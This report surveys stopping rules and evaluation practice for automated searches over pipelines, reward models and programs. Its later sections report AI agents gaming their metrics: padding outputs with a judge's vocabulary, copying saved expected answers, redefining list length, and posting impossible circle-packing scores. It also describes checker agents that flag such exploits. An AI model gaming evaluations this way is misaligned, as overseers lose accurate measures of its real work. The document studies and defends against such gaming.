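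*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which studies how to choose among software agents on a limited evaluation budget, tested a rule that stops evaluating once the predicted benefit of further tests is small. In one setting, the rule reduced budget use by 16 percentage points but lowered the selection score from 0.756 to 0.614. On some other benchmarks, it saved more of the budget with little loss in score, partly because those benchmarks couldn't distinguish the agents anyway.

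Testing both versions on the same tasks requires fewer expert judgments. If their outcomes differ on 15 percent of tasks, about 470 tasks are enough to detect the five-point fall, so experts make 940 judgments instead of 3,060. This works for recorded tasks that the team can replay, but not for live customers, who each deal with only one version.

A team that saves every version can also do most of the grading after the search ends. Suppose it has 20 versions, and true quality rises to a single peak and then falls. The team grades two versions near the middle, discards the worse one and every version beyond it, and repeats. If grades are exact, grading six versions is enough to find the best one. Real grades are noisy, but mistakes near the peak lose little quality, and versions far from the peak should be easier to tell apart. If true quality has two peaks, the procedure may find the lower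 one.

Saved versions help with delayed outcomes too. If the search runs one round a day and outcomes take 30 days, the result for round 10 arrives at round 40. The team has wasted a month of computing but can still go back to round 10. However, it had to let real customers use the round 10 version to get that result.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

Checking during the search saves computing but creates more chances to stop by mistake. If each check has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, a rule that stops at the first alarm will halt 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, of healthy runs over 20 independent checks. The team could require several alarms in a row, as in the table. The last two columns give the average number of checks needed to catch a real decline, depending on how likely each check is to detect it.

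| Alarms in a row | Healthy runs halted | Checks needed, 80% power | Checks needed, 30% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.8 | 14 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 4.8 | 51 |

Requiring three alarms works well when each check is large. With small checks, the search would probably be over before the rule stopped it.

The figures for healthy runs also assume that the checks are independent, which they won't be if the team compares every new version with the same earlier one. If luck raised the earlier version's grade, all the later versions will look worse. When every version gets the same number of judgments, reusing the earlier version raises the false-alarm rate for three in a row from 1.6 to about 9 percent. The rate would be even higher if the team picked that version because its measured grade was the best so far.

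*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind for companies that train many customers' models on shared hardware. The rule evaluates each training job at regular intervals on a measure separate from the reward. If the score falls twice in a row, it ends the job and keeps the best saved version.

The rule was tested in a simulator with 200 jobs, about 80 percent of them RLHF. In 60 percent of the RLHF jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through training and then fell. In the other 40 percent, the score rose until the end of training, apart from noise.

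| Rule | Bad runs caught | Stops that were correct | Healthy jobs halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every RLHF job at a fixed point | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |

The 64.5 percent in the last column can't be the share of healthy RLHF jobs that the fixed rule halted, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, because that rule halts every RLHF job. The figure makes sense only if the healthy total also includes the other kinds of job, which the rule doesn't halt. EvalStop still does far better, halting about 2.3 percent of healthy RLHF jobs while the fixed rule halted all of them.

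EvalStop's advantage depends on how precise the evaluation is. When Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise to 0.05, EvalStop caught 89 percent of bad runs and 91 percent of its stops were correct. At 0.12, these figures fell to 70 and 81 percent. If the score were a success rate near 60 percent, noise of 0.05 would correspond to about 100 judgments per check and noise of 0.12 to about 17. The simulated declines ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, however, and a decline of 0.05 would be much harder to catch, especially with few expert judgments.

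The right number of declines to wait for also depends on how often evaluations run. With evaluations every 15 percent of training, a rule that waited for four declines almost never stopped a job, because so few evaluations remained after the peak. The two-decline rule saved 24 percent of the planned computing with evaluations every 5 percent of training, but less than 1 percent with evaluations every 30 percent.

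EvalStop would usually stop a healthy run that levels off. When true quality is flat and the noise is independent, any three scores in a row have a one in six chance of being in falling order, so the rule would stop about 97 percent of such runs within 20 evaluations. Stopping on a true plateau does no harm, but a slow rise hidden by noise would look almost the same, so the rule could also stop runs that are still improving.

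These results all come from simulated training curves. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is replaying the rule on records of real training runs. They also built the simulator so that training loss levels off at similar times in good and bad runs, which largely explains why the rule based on loss did poorly. Most importantly, they assume that the separate evaluation measures true quality, and EvalStop can't detect an exploit that also raises the evaluation's scores.

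### Tests that allow repeated looks

Ordinary significance tests assume that the team fixed the sample size in advance. *AdapBench* (2026), a paper on testing software performance, warns that the tests' false-positive guarantee "collapses under peeking". In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured this for a common way of monitoring an LLM judge. Repeating a standard test after every new observation raised a false alarm on 75 percent of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

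Sequential tests avoid this problem. One kind works like a series of bets against a hypothesis. Suppose the company wants to know if the success rate has fallen below 60 percent. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that it has. After each judged conversation, the company updates the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth · (1 + λ(0.6 − x))

Here x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet, which the company must choose before seeing the result. With λ = 0.208, a failure multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a success multiplies it by 0.917. If the true rate is 60 percent or more, these bets don't make money on average, so a large gain in wealth is evidence that the true rate is below 60 percent.

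Statisticians call this wealth an e-process. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains that if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks. The company can check after every conversation, stop when the wealth reaches 20, and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5 percent over the whole search. This limit holds even if the pipeline changes between conversations, as long as every version really succeeds at least 60 percent of the time.

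If the true rate is 55 percent, the bettor needs about 590 judgments on average to reach 20, and if it is 50 percent, about 200. A conventional test against the same 60 percent standard needs about 600 judgments for 80 percent power at the smaller fall, and allows only one look. (The earlier figure of 1,530 was higher mainly because the team also had to measure the first version's success rate.)

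This test is slow to detect a decline after a good start, because the bettor loses money while the pipeline is good. After 300 conversations at a 65 percent success rate, the bettor's wealth would typically be about 0.01. If the rate then fell to 55 percent, the bettor would need roughly 900 extra judgments to recover the losses. The company could instead start a new bet for each version, but with 20 versions it would have to raise the threshold to 400 to keep the same overall guarantee. That would double the average number of judgments needed to detect a fall to 55 percent.

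A fixed standard can also miss the turning point. If success rises from 50 to 70 percent and then falls to 62, a standard of 60 percent won't detect the fall. To detect it, the company can run each new version and a saved earlier one on the same tasks, and bet on which will do better when their outcomes differ. If the outcomes differ on 15 percent of tasks and the earlier version does better on two-thirds of those, the test needs fewer than 400 tasks on average. Each time the company picks a new version to compare against, it must start a new test with its own share of the allowed false alarms.

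### Getting more from each expert label

A cheap judge can reduce the number of expert grades needed, even if its scores aren't treated as final. Li describes a monitor in which a cheap judge scores everything and a stronger one scores a random sample. The monitor then adjusts the cheap judge's average by the average difference between the two judges' scores on the sample. Experts could replace the stronger judge.

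The number of expert labels this saves depends on how often the judge and the experts agree. Suppose both pass 60 percent of conversations and scoring extra conversations with the judge costs almost nothing. The best correction of this kind then reduces the number of expert labels by about a third if they agree 80 percent of the time, and by about four-fifths if they agree 95 percent of the time. A search that exploits the judge will probably make them agree less often, so the correction will save fewer labels. The corrected estimate remains sound, though, as long as experts grade a random sample of the latest version's answers.

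Teams should also check each kind of task separately. In Li's experiments, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild drop confined to one topic, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did, even when the stronger judge scored 30 percent of the items. An exploit that works only on refund requests might be just as hard to find in an overall average.

The judge can also change, for example when its supplier updates the model. Li's remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled answers that the current judge rescores from time to time. The answers never change, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. The method correctly identified an unannounced switch to a different model in all 60 test runs. After a change to stricter scoring instructions, it gave the right explanation in 110 of 120 runs.

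An anchor set can't detect overoptimization, because its scores don't change when a search finds answers that fool an unchanged judge. Only new labels on the pipeline's current answers can reveal the problem. The team could also use those labels to estimate θ, the angle between proxy and true reward in Karwowski and colleagues' rule.

When a check repeats every task several times, a team can run fewer trials by repeating only the uncertain tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. In an evaluation with 200 tasks and 10 repetitions, it removed between 57 and 97 percent of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. The method would probably save much less work when experts grade each conversation only once.

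### Refreshing the proxy and resuming

A decline doesn't have to end the project. The team can collect new labels on the pipeline's latest outputs, use them to improve the judge or train a new reward model, and search again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that their fitted curve for reinforcement learning, gain = d(α − β log d), applies afresh after each update. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the total gain is

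k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + β·d·log k

The last term is the extra gain from refreshing. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and a total distance of 4.5, the gain is 1.8 with one round and about 4.3 with four.

This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add together. It also implies the best possible gain is proportional to k, so ten rounds could give ten times the gain of one. The gain can't keep growing this way if true quality has a ceiling, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. In their account, refreshing also doesn't reduce the losses already included in α, such as those from random noise.

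Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated refreshing over four rounds. In each round, the current 410-million-parameter language model answered 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model serving as the gold standard labelled pairs of answers. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller reward model and optimized the language model for a fixed 6,000 steps.

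Refreshing helped a lot. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the model had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances in the runs that restarted from the original model, whichever labels they used. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained in the fourth. So the growing benefit in Gao and colleagues' formula didn't continue for long, at least with these small models.

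Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels or a sample of the same size. Averaging the old and new reward models gave little improvement over using the newest one alone, although combining them worked better when the models were larger.

Starting each round from the original language model and optimizing it against the improved reward model worked most reliably. Runs that continued from the latest model often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the latest model and the model it had started from worked better, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

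This counts against resuming, which Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes. But Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the same number of steps, so they didn't test resuming from a version saved before the decline. They suggest that early stopping is especially important for teams that don't restart from the original model. A pipeline team could try both resuming and restarting with the refreshed judge and have experts compare the results. Restarting would at least remove any instructions the search had added to raise the old judge's scores.

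Updating the reward model more often doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates continually between updating the reward model and the language model, and reports that earlier algorithms of this kind "tank" after some number of batches. Frequent updates can also take too much compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) calls retraining the reward model at every iteration computationally prohibitive, and proposes a small added component that uses the language model's internal states to keep the reward model up to date.

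*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old examples that resemble the model's current outputs, so it doesn't need new labels. It reports better results than standard RLHF on summarization and chatbot data. Reweighting can correct the balance of the old data, but it can't show that people dislike a new exploit if nothing in that data resembles it.

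When a team collects new labels, it should hold some back to test the refreshed judge. But if it holds back half of 2,000 expert grades, those 1,000 are too few to reliably detect a five-point fall by comparing two versions on separate conversations.

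## Studies of automated search on noisy validation scores

Most automated searches get no expert grades. They keep the candidate with the best validation score, and the team learns how good it really is only after putting it to use. Researchers can study these searches by scoring each leading candidate on a test set that the search never uses. Because the test set normally uses the same metric as the validation score, it can show that a candidate won by luck, but not that the metric measures the wrong thing.

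Much of this evidence comes from hyperparameter optimization, in which a program tries many configurations (combinations of settings, such as a model's learning rate) and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. A search over whole pipelines can change far more than these settings, but it also keeps the candidate with the best validation score.

### How often tuning goes too far

At any point in a search, the leader is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define overtuning as the current leader's test error minus the lowest test error of any leader up to that point. Here is an invented search with four successive leaders:

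| Leader | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 18 | 19 |
| 3 | 17 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 21 |

The search ends with 2 points of overtuning, because the second leader had a test error of 19 and the last leader has 21. To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement any leader made over the first configuration, here 3 points. The relative overtuning is then 0.67, meaning the search lost two-thirds of its gain. A value above 1 means the search ended with a worse configuration than it started with, which they call severe overtuning.

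They calculated relative overtuning for the tuning records of seven published studies, which covered tree-based models, neural networks and other methods. About 60 percent of runs had none, 70 percent had less than 0.1, and about 10 percent had severe overtuning. One study had almost no overtuning, while two had some in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15 percent.

These percentages leave out the 38.5 percent of runs in which no leader improved on the first configuration's test score by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by such a small improvement would give meaningless values. In some of these runs the search probably made no difference. But the run in the table would also have been left out if its test errors had been 22, 23, 24 and 25, with each new leader worse than the last. The severe cases make up about 6 percent of all runs, so at least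 that share of searches ended up worse than they started, and the true share could be a good deal higher.

Overtuning is measured in hindsight by comparing the final leader with the best earlier one, so some will occur even when searching longer is the right decision. The 40 percent figure therefore does not show that those searches should have stopped sooner. Suppose true quality and noise are independent and normal, each with variance 1. A new leader that outscores the old one by 0.5 is better by 0.25 on average, but it is worse 40 percent of the time. After a few such replacements, one of the earlier leaders may well have been better than the current one. No one could have known which, and a team that always refused the replacement would do worse on average.

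### What raises the risk

Schneider and colleagues studied what makes overtuning likely by fitting a statistical model to 14,400 random searches, each of 500 configurations, on ten classification datasets. The searches differed in the learning method, the metric, the amount of data and how they estimated validation error. The simplest estimate, a holdout, uses a single split into training and validation data. Cross-validation divides the data into several parts, validates on each part in turn after training on the others, and averages the results.

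Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by nearly half, and repeating five-fold cross-validation five times cut them by 38 percent compared with a holdout. Overtuning was more likely with flexible models. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model.

The fitted model implies that, on an average dataset, a CatBoost search with 500 examples, holdout validation and accuracy as its metric has a 72 percent chance of some overtuning by the end. With 5,000 examples and repeated cross-validation, the chance is 46 percent. These figures are rough because the model doesn't include interactions between the factors.

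Searching longer also raised the odds of overtuning, but the fitted curve levels off after about 380 configurations, and the odds at 250 are already almost the same as at 500. Stopping these searches halfway would therefore have prevented very little overtuning, and improving the validation would have helped much more.

Other studies disagree about the effect of longer searches. According to Schneider and colleagues, Fabris and Freitas found no significant correlation between the number of iterations and the gap between validation and test scores on 17 datasets, while Schröder and colleagues found a positive correlation for Bayesian optimization on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimization uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose what to try next. In Schneider and colleagues' own comparison, two Bayesian optimizers were slightly more likely than random search to overtune, but they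 lost about a quarter less when they did.

The gap between validation and test scores is a poor guide to overtuning here too. In some searches, the program drew a new random split for each configuration instead of reusing the same one. With a holdout and ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, this widened the final gap by about 0.05. Yet the odds of overtuning fell by 23 percent, and the chosen configurations did better on test data. Across all settings combined, however, new splits made overtuning slightly more common.

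### Thirty-four attempts at six models

An extreme example comes from *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard. Running every task is expensive, so the researchers had a coding agent search for a good way to estimate a model's full score from a small selection of tasks. The search used results from six models on 107 tasks. Each candidate method had to pick 32 tasks and predict a model's score on all 107.

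To validate a method, the researchers fitted it to five of the six models and measured its prediction error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The coding agent received only this validation error and could revise its method. The researchers used a seventh model as a test, and the agent never had access to its results.

Over 34 candidate methods, validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. An increase of 0.1 on a single test model is too small to show that the later methods were worse, but the search clearly did not reduce error on that model.

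Cross-validation failed to prevent this because the coding agent kept revising its methods in response to the validation error. Each method was fitted without the model it had to predict, but the agent had chosen that method partly because earlier versions predicted that model badly. The validation error was also averaged over only six models, each with two scores (with and without partial credit), so the agent had few data points to fit.

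This is sampling error, but adding more tasks would probably not have fixed it. The methods had to work on new models, so Aggarwal and colleagues needed results from more models. A support company could make the same mistake by testing its pipelines on 2,000 conversations from only six business customers. If the company treated each conversation as independent, the standard error would look tiny, but the winning pipeline might still do no better for a seventh customer.

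### Do research agents overfit?

AI research agents search over whole programs. On MLE-bench, a common test for them, an agent enters past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. It writes and runs many programs, compares them on validation data and submits one to be scored on a hidden test set. The agent earns a medal if that score would have won one in the original competition.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) compared several search methods and sets of editing steps in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. Their best combination raised the medal rate on a lighter version of the benchmark from 39.6 to 47.7 percent. Medal rates would have been 9 to 13 points higher if the agents had chosen their final submissions by test score instead of validation score. That difference is at least as large as the gain from the better design. They also reported that performance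 got worse over long searches, which looked like overfitting to the validation data.

Better selection could gain at most these 9 to 13 points, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck on the test set.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, a paper by several of the same researchers, blame the decline on noisy evaluation instead. In the earlier setup, each agent chose its own validation procedure and reported its own score. For their new agent, also called AIRA2, they moved the scoring out of the agent's control and divided the labelled data into three parts:

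- 80 percent is for training, and the agent can use it freely.
- 10 percent is for the search. A separate program scores each candidate on it and returns only the score, so the agent never has the labels.
- 10 percent is for choosing the final submission, and has no influence on the search.

The competition's own test set stays separate from all three. Every candidate in every run gets the same split. They tested this on 30 competitions with three runs each, and measured the percentage of human entrants that the agent would have beaten.

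| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and fixed | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Chosen and reported by the agent | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

With hidden, fixed evaluation, performance continued to rise for three days. Between 24 and 72 hours, the average result improved on 24 of the 30 competitions, fell on 2, and was already at 100 on the other 4. With self-reported scores, the averages barely changed after 24 hours. The average result fell by 0.5, with standard errors of more than 4, and the medal rate rose from 46.5 to 47.5 percent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that performance peaked early and then degraded, confirming the earlier finding, but the longer search seems to have been mostly a waste of computing rather than harmful.

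Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that if the search had overfitted to its 10 percent of the data, a submission chosen on that data should have got worse with time and been clearly worse than one chosen on the untouched 10 percent. Instead, it kept improving, and the difference between the two was marginal. This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit much within 72 hours, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues allow that overfitting could become a problem with more computing.

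It is less certain whether noise caused the decline in the earlier study. The comparison makes four changes at once: it fixes the split, hides the labels, takes scoring away from the agent and reserves separate data for the final choice. It can show that the combination works, but not which changes matter. The reserved data probably added little, since making the final choice using the search data worked nearly as well.

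Fixing the split is a plausible cause of AIRA2's advantage, because candidates scored on the same split tend to have similar errors, which partly cancel when their scores are compared. Suppose each validation score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If two candidates are scored on independent splits, the error in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If they are scored on the same split and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to 0.9 points. However, Schneider and colleagues found that using new splits for each configuration did little harm overall and sometimes helped, so fixing the split may not explain much of the advantage.

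Taking the scoring away from the agents may have mattered more. In one competition, an agent's validation code compared text labels with numbers, and a standard software function returned an error of 0.0 whatever the predictions were. A search that relied on this score would rank that program first indefinitely. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list such bugs alongside lucky splits as sources of a corrupted search signal, but a bug that gives a perfect score regardless of the predictions is misspecification rather than noise.

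*Pro² Agent* (2026) also reports that extending the search to 48 hours raised its agent's medal rate across all 75 MLE-bench competitions to 76 percent, 5.3 points above the best competing system it lists, which had 24 hours. A medal rate can hide declines, because an entry that drops from a high gold to a low one still counts the same. Still, this increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that long searches generally ruin their own results.

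Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts AIRA2's performance from the number of parallel agents and the length of the search. It fits the measured results well, but a team can't use it to find a turning point, because in the formula performance always rises towards 100 percent as the search gets longer.

For a team with self-reported scores, when the search stops matters much less than how its results are scored. Stopping at 24 hours instead of 72 would have saved two-thirds of the time and changed the average result by half a point. Switching to hidden, fixed scores and searching for the full 72 hours raised the average by nearly 20 points. Hidden scores don't remove every shortcut, though, since on another benchmark the same agent found test answers elsewhere.

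### Rules for ending a search

The simplest rule in use, called patience, stops the search when a fixed number of candidates in a row have failed to beat the leader. It works with any search that produces scores, including one that rewrites prompts or workflows, but someone has to choose the number. If one new candidate in 20 beats the leader, a patience of 10 would end the search before the next improvement 60 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a patience of 50.

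When progress stalls, that may also be a reason to change how the search works. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 18 machine learning research tasks, found that a simple greedy search nearly matched the best tree search and tended to work better where improvements were plentiful. The paper then introduced an agent that switches to broader exploration when improvement stalls, and this agent outperformed all six others tested. A patience rule might have stopped it just before it began exploring more broadly.

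Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, proposed a rule that adapts to the data. It compares two quantities:

1. The largest improvement that is still plausible. A statistical model of the results so far gives an upper and a lower limit on the validation error of every configuration, tried or not. The rule takes the lowest upper limit among the configurations already tried and subtracts the lowest lower limit anywhere.
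2. The statistical error in the leader's own score. With k-fold cross-validation, the rule estimates the variance of this score as (1/k + 1/(k − 1)) · s², where s² is the variance of the leader's results across the k parts of the data.

The search stops when the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the uncertainty in the leader's score. With ten-fold cross-validation, that uncertainty is the square root of 0.21s², where s is the standard deviation of the leader's results across the ten parts. If s is 3 points, the uncertainty is about 1.4 points. If the lowest upper limit on the error rate is 15.0 percent and the lowest lower limit is 13.8 percent, at most 1.2 points of improvement are plausible. This is less than 1.4, so the search stops.

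The justification is a short proof. Let ε be the largest error that the validation score makes for any configuration, and let r be how far the leader's validation error is above the lowest possible one. The leader's true error can then exceed the best possible true error by at most

2ε + r

One ε allows for the leader's score being too good, and the other allows for the best configuration's score being too bad. Once r is much smaller than ε, reducing r further hardly improves the guarantee.

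Makarova and colleagues tested the rule on 19 small datasets with two learning methods, random forests and XGBoost, and compared it with searches that ran for the full 200 configurations.

| Rule | Time saved (random forest / XGBoost) | Average increase in test error |
|---|---|---|
| Patience of 10 | 84% / 84% | 3.1% / 5.1% |
| Patience of 30 | 69% / 67% | 2.2% / 2.6% |
| Patience of 50 | 50% / 50% | 1.5% / 2.1% |
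| Makarova and colleagues' rule | 32% / 14% | 0.4% / 0.3% |
| The same rule with a looser threshold | 58% / 22% | 1.3% / 0.6% |

They also tried rules that stop when the expected improvement, or the probability of any improvement, drops below a threshold. These rules cut the time by 72 to 90 percent but raised test error by 4 to 6 percent.

Makarova and colleagues' rule lost the least quality, mainly because it searched for longer. In some cases it gave a lower test error than the full search, which they interpret as a sign that the full search had overfitted. On average, though, every rule in this comparison did slightly worse than not stopping. This is expected in theory, because ordinary noise reduces the return on further search without making it negative. These rules are good at saving computation, but the full search lost little quality that stopping early could have preserved.

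The researchers' estimate of the possible improvement was also sometimes wrong. They tested the rule on 200 neural network searches where the best available result was known. When they set the threshold at one percentage point, the rule stopped every search, but 41 of them could still have improved by more than one point.

Schneider and colleagues later tested whether the rule reduces overtuning. With five-fold cross-validation and a Bayesian optimizer, it reduced overtuning by about 24 percent when any occurred. They consider this a fairly small effect, and suggest that stopping too early may miss better configurations and that the variance of a cross-validation score is hard to estimate. Less overtuning also doesn't necessarily mean a better result. A search that stops after its first configuration has no overtuning, because it has not replaced a better configuration with a worse one.

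A team can instead let the search continue and be more careful about which candidate it keeps. Schneider and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Ng in 1997, that estimates how many candidates a search can compare before it starts to overfit, then picks one at a chosen percentile of validation score rather than the top one. It works well when scores are noisy but is too cautious when they aren't. A team can also fit a statistical model to all the results and choose the candidate it predicts will be best, which reduces the effect of a single lucky score. Lévesque found that this could improve test results when tuning on 118 datasets. Setting aside separate data for the final choice made them worse in the same study, because it left less data for the search.

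### Why an exploit doesn't trigger these rules

All of these rules test whether the score can still improve, or whether an improvement is larger than chance would explain. An exploit produces a real, repeatable improvement in the score, so it passes both tests.

In the proof behind Makarova and colleagues' rule, ε covers every kind of error, including misspecification. If a support company's judge overrates padded answers by 30 points, ε is at least 30, and the proof guarantees only that the winner is within about 60 points of the best pipeline. But no one can measure ε, so the rule replaces it with the standard deviation of the leader's score, treating the bias as negligible. This is reasonable for cross-validation with the right metric, but with a biased judge, the bias may be by far the largest part of ε.

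Suppose the company's search has levelled off at a judge rating of 80, with a statistical error of 1.4 points. The rule might stop it there. But if, before stopping, the search finds that padding raises the rating to 85, the plausible further improvement is likely to grow, and a patience rule starts counting again from zero. The search then keeps refining the padding until the rating levels off at, say, 95. Either rule now stops the search and returns the most heavily padded pipeline.

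More data can make this worse. If the company rates 2,000 conversations per candidate instead of 200, the statistical error falls from 1.4 points to about 0.45. The rule then lets the search continue on much smaller gains in rating, including gains that come only from padding. A larger sample reduces the effect of luck, but here it also prolongs a search that is moving in the wrong direction.

The faulty validation code from the Kaggle competition would give the same error of 0.0 on every part of the data, so the estimated variance would be zero and Makarova and colleagues' rule would almost never stop the search. A patience rule would stop it soon, because nothing can beat a perfect score, but would return the faulty program.

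A hidden test set exposes the faulty program because the test uses separate scoring code. But if the judge used in the search also rated the test conversations, the padding would go undetected and the measured overtuning would be zero.

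## Reports of searches and deployed systems that exploited their metrics

Most stopping rules act only after some bad results. EvalStop, for example, waits for two falls in a row. The delay does little harm if true quality declines slowly, but a search can also ruin a pipeline with a single edit, without a gradual decline first. Reports from people who ran such searches, or released systems trained in a similar way, give some idea of how these failures happen and what fixes them.

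### A prompt search that copied the judge's vocabulary

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes several months of automated prompt search in production, mostly for reviewing contracts. In the compliance tests, an agent had to decide whether a clause broke the rules, quote the offending text and explain the problem. An LLM judge compared the explanation with one from a human reviewer. The search changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

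Stopping before this edit would have spared readers the preamble, but it wouldn't have made the agent better at finding defects. Wahi doesn't say who noticed the problem, or how. The compliance test sets were also small, with 9 to 19 cases each. In a set that size, 23.1 percent can only be 3 out of 13, while 80.0 percent requires a total of 5, 10 or 15, so the two rates probably come from different numbers of cases. The jump is probably too large to be luck, but a modest change in precision could easily have gone undetected.

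Wahi's current system ends a search when the pass rate on its training cases hasn't improved for three rounds. The preamble would have counted as progress under this patience rule. The system also raises a warning when the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, but that wouldn't have helped either, because the same judge scores both sets.

Another abrupt failure in the same report occurred in an early prototype, where the search was improving a judge of code quality. The score was the average distance between the judge's ratings and reference ratings on a five-point scale. One edit replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the evaluation software silently filled in a 3 for every item. Because a flat 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search promoted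 the placeholder prompt. The report's main text says that only a human audit caught this, but its table of automatic rejections includes the same incident, so it isn't clear what caught it.

Agents with access to files also found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 100 percent on a set of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1 percent once the files were gone. A mistake in one case revealed the copying. The case required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do, so a perfect score was possible only by using the saved answers. Wahi now includes impossible cases on purpose. Stopping the search earlier would not have helped, because the files were available from the first run.

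In another incident, the search made a contract-reviewing agent worse. A fault in the software that loaded human labels marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant. The agent's correct flags for missing tax clauses then looked like errors, so the search deleted its tax rules. Stopping just before that edit or undoing it afterward would have saved the rules, but any later search would probably have deleted them again until someone corrected the labels.

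The system already undoes an edit when the measured score drops. Over roughly fifty rounds it did this six times, once after a pass rate fell from 88.9 to 33.3 percent, and each time it could restore the previous prompt without abandoning the project. This works well for sudden damage that lowers the score, but it does nothing about an edit that raises the score for the wrong reason.

### Mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

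AlphaEvolve is a search system from Google DeepMind in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that scores each new version. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months.

Exploits were common with AlphaEvolve. One mathematician said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating." Another described a program that defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but if that function uses a list's length, a list that returns a false length has much the same effect.

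The interface includes a critique agent that checks an experiment's setup against a list of known loopholes before the search begins, so a new kind of exploit can get past it. Users found the agent helpful, but exploits still appeared regularly during searches. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how often exploits occurred with and without the agent, so its benefit is hard to judge.

The mathematicians had to notice the exploits themselves. They checked a new experiment several times on the first day, then every day or every few days. They got some clues from the score chart, such as whether gains were too small to be more than rounding error, but most charts had the same shape, with fast early gains followed by slow ones. They relied heavily on the mathematical objects the programs produced and on pictures of them. If the task is to pack circles without overlap, for example, a picture can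 show that the circles overlap regardless of the score.

The study's participants usually responded by changing the experiment and running it again. One participant's experiments on a single problem began with short runs and moved to runs of several days as the setup improved. So these users stopped searches early to find faults in the metric without using much compute, and they usually had no interest in keeping the best candidate from an abandoned run.

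One mathematician wanted to solve a problem with as few planes as possible, but the original score didn't show whether the search was getting closer. Partial credit would show this, but the mathematician warned that a 99 percent solution to such a problem can look very different from a complete one. The team suggested heavily penalizing anything left out. A score that rewards only complete solutions is probably harder to exploit, but it may leave the search without a measure of progress.

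### Checking every candidate

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a similar system that looks for exploits during the search. After each candidate gets its score, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or games the evaluation. Vesper doesn't use flagged candidates as parents for new ones. Otherwise, one exploit with an enormous score could become the ancestor of most later candidates.

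The test task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, to maximize the sum of their radii. The total area of the circles can't exceed 1, which limits the sum to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The best human result was 2.634. In searches without the second agent, the stronger of two language models produced scores above 10 billion.

The table shows the best valid score from two runs in each condition. In conditions without a second agent, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded any score above 3 before reporting the best. Some searches could also consult a database of past attempts.

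| Model | Database | Candidates flagged | Best score with second agent | Best score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
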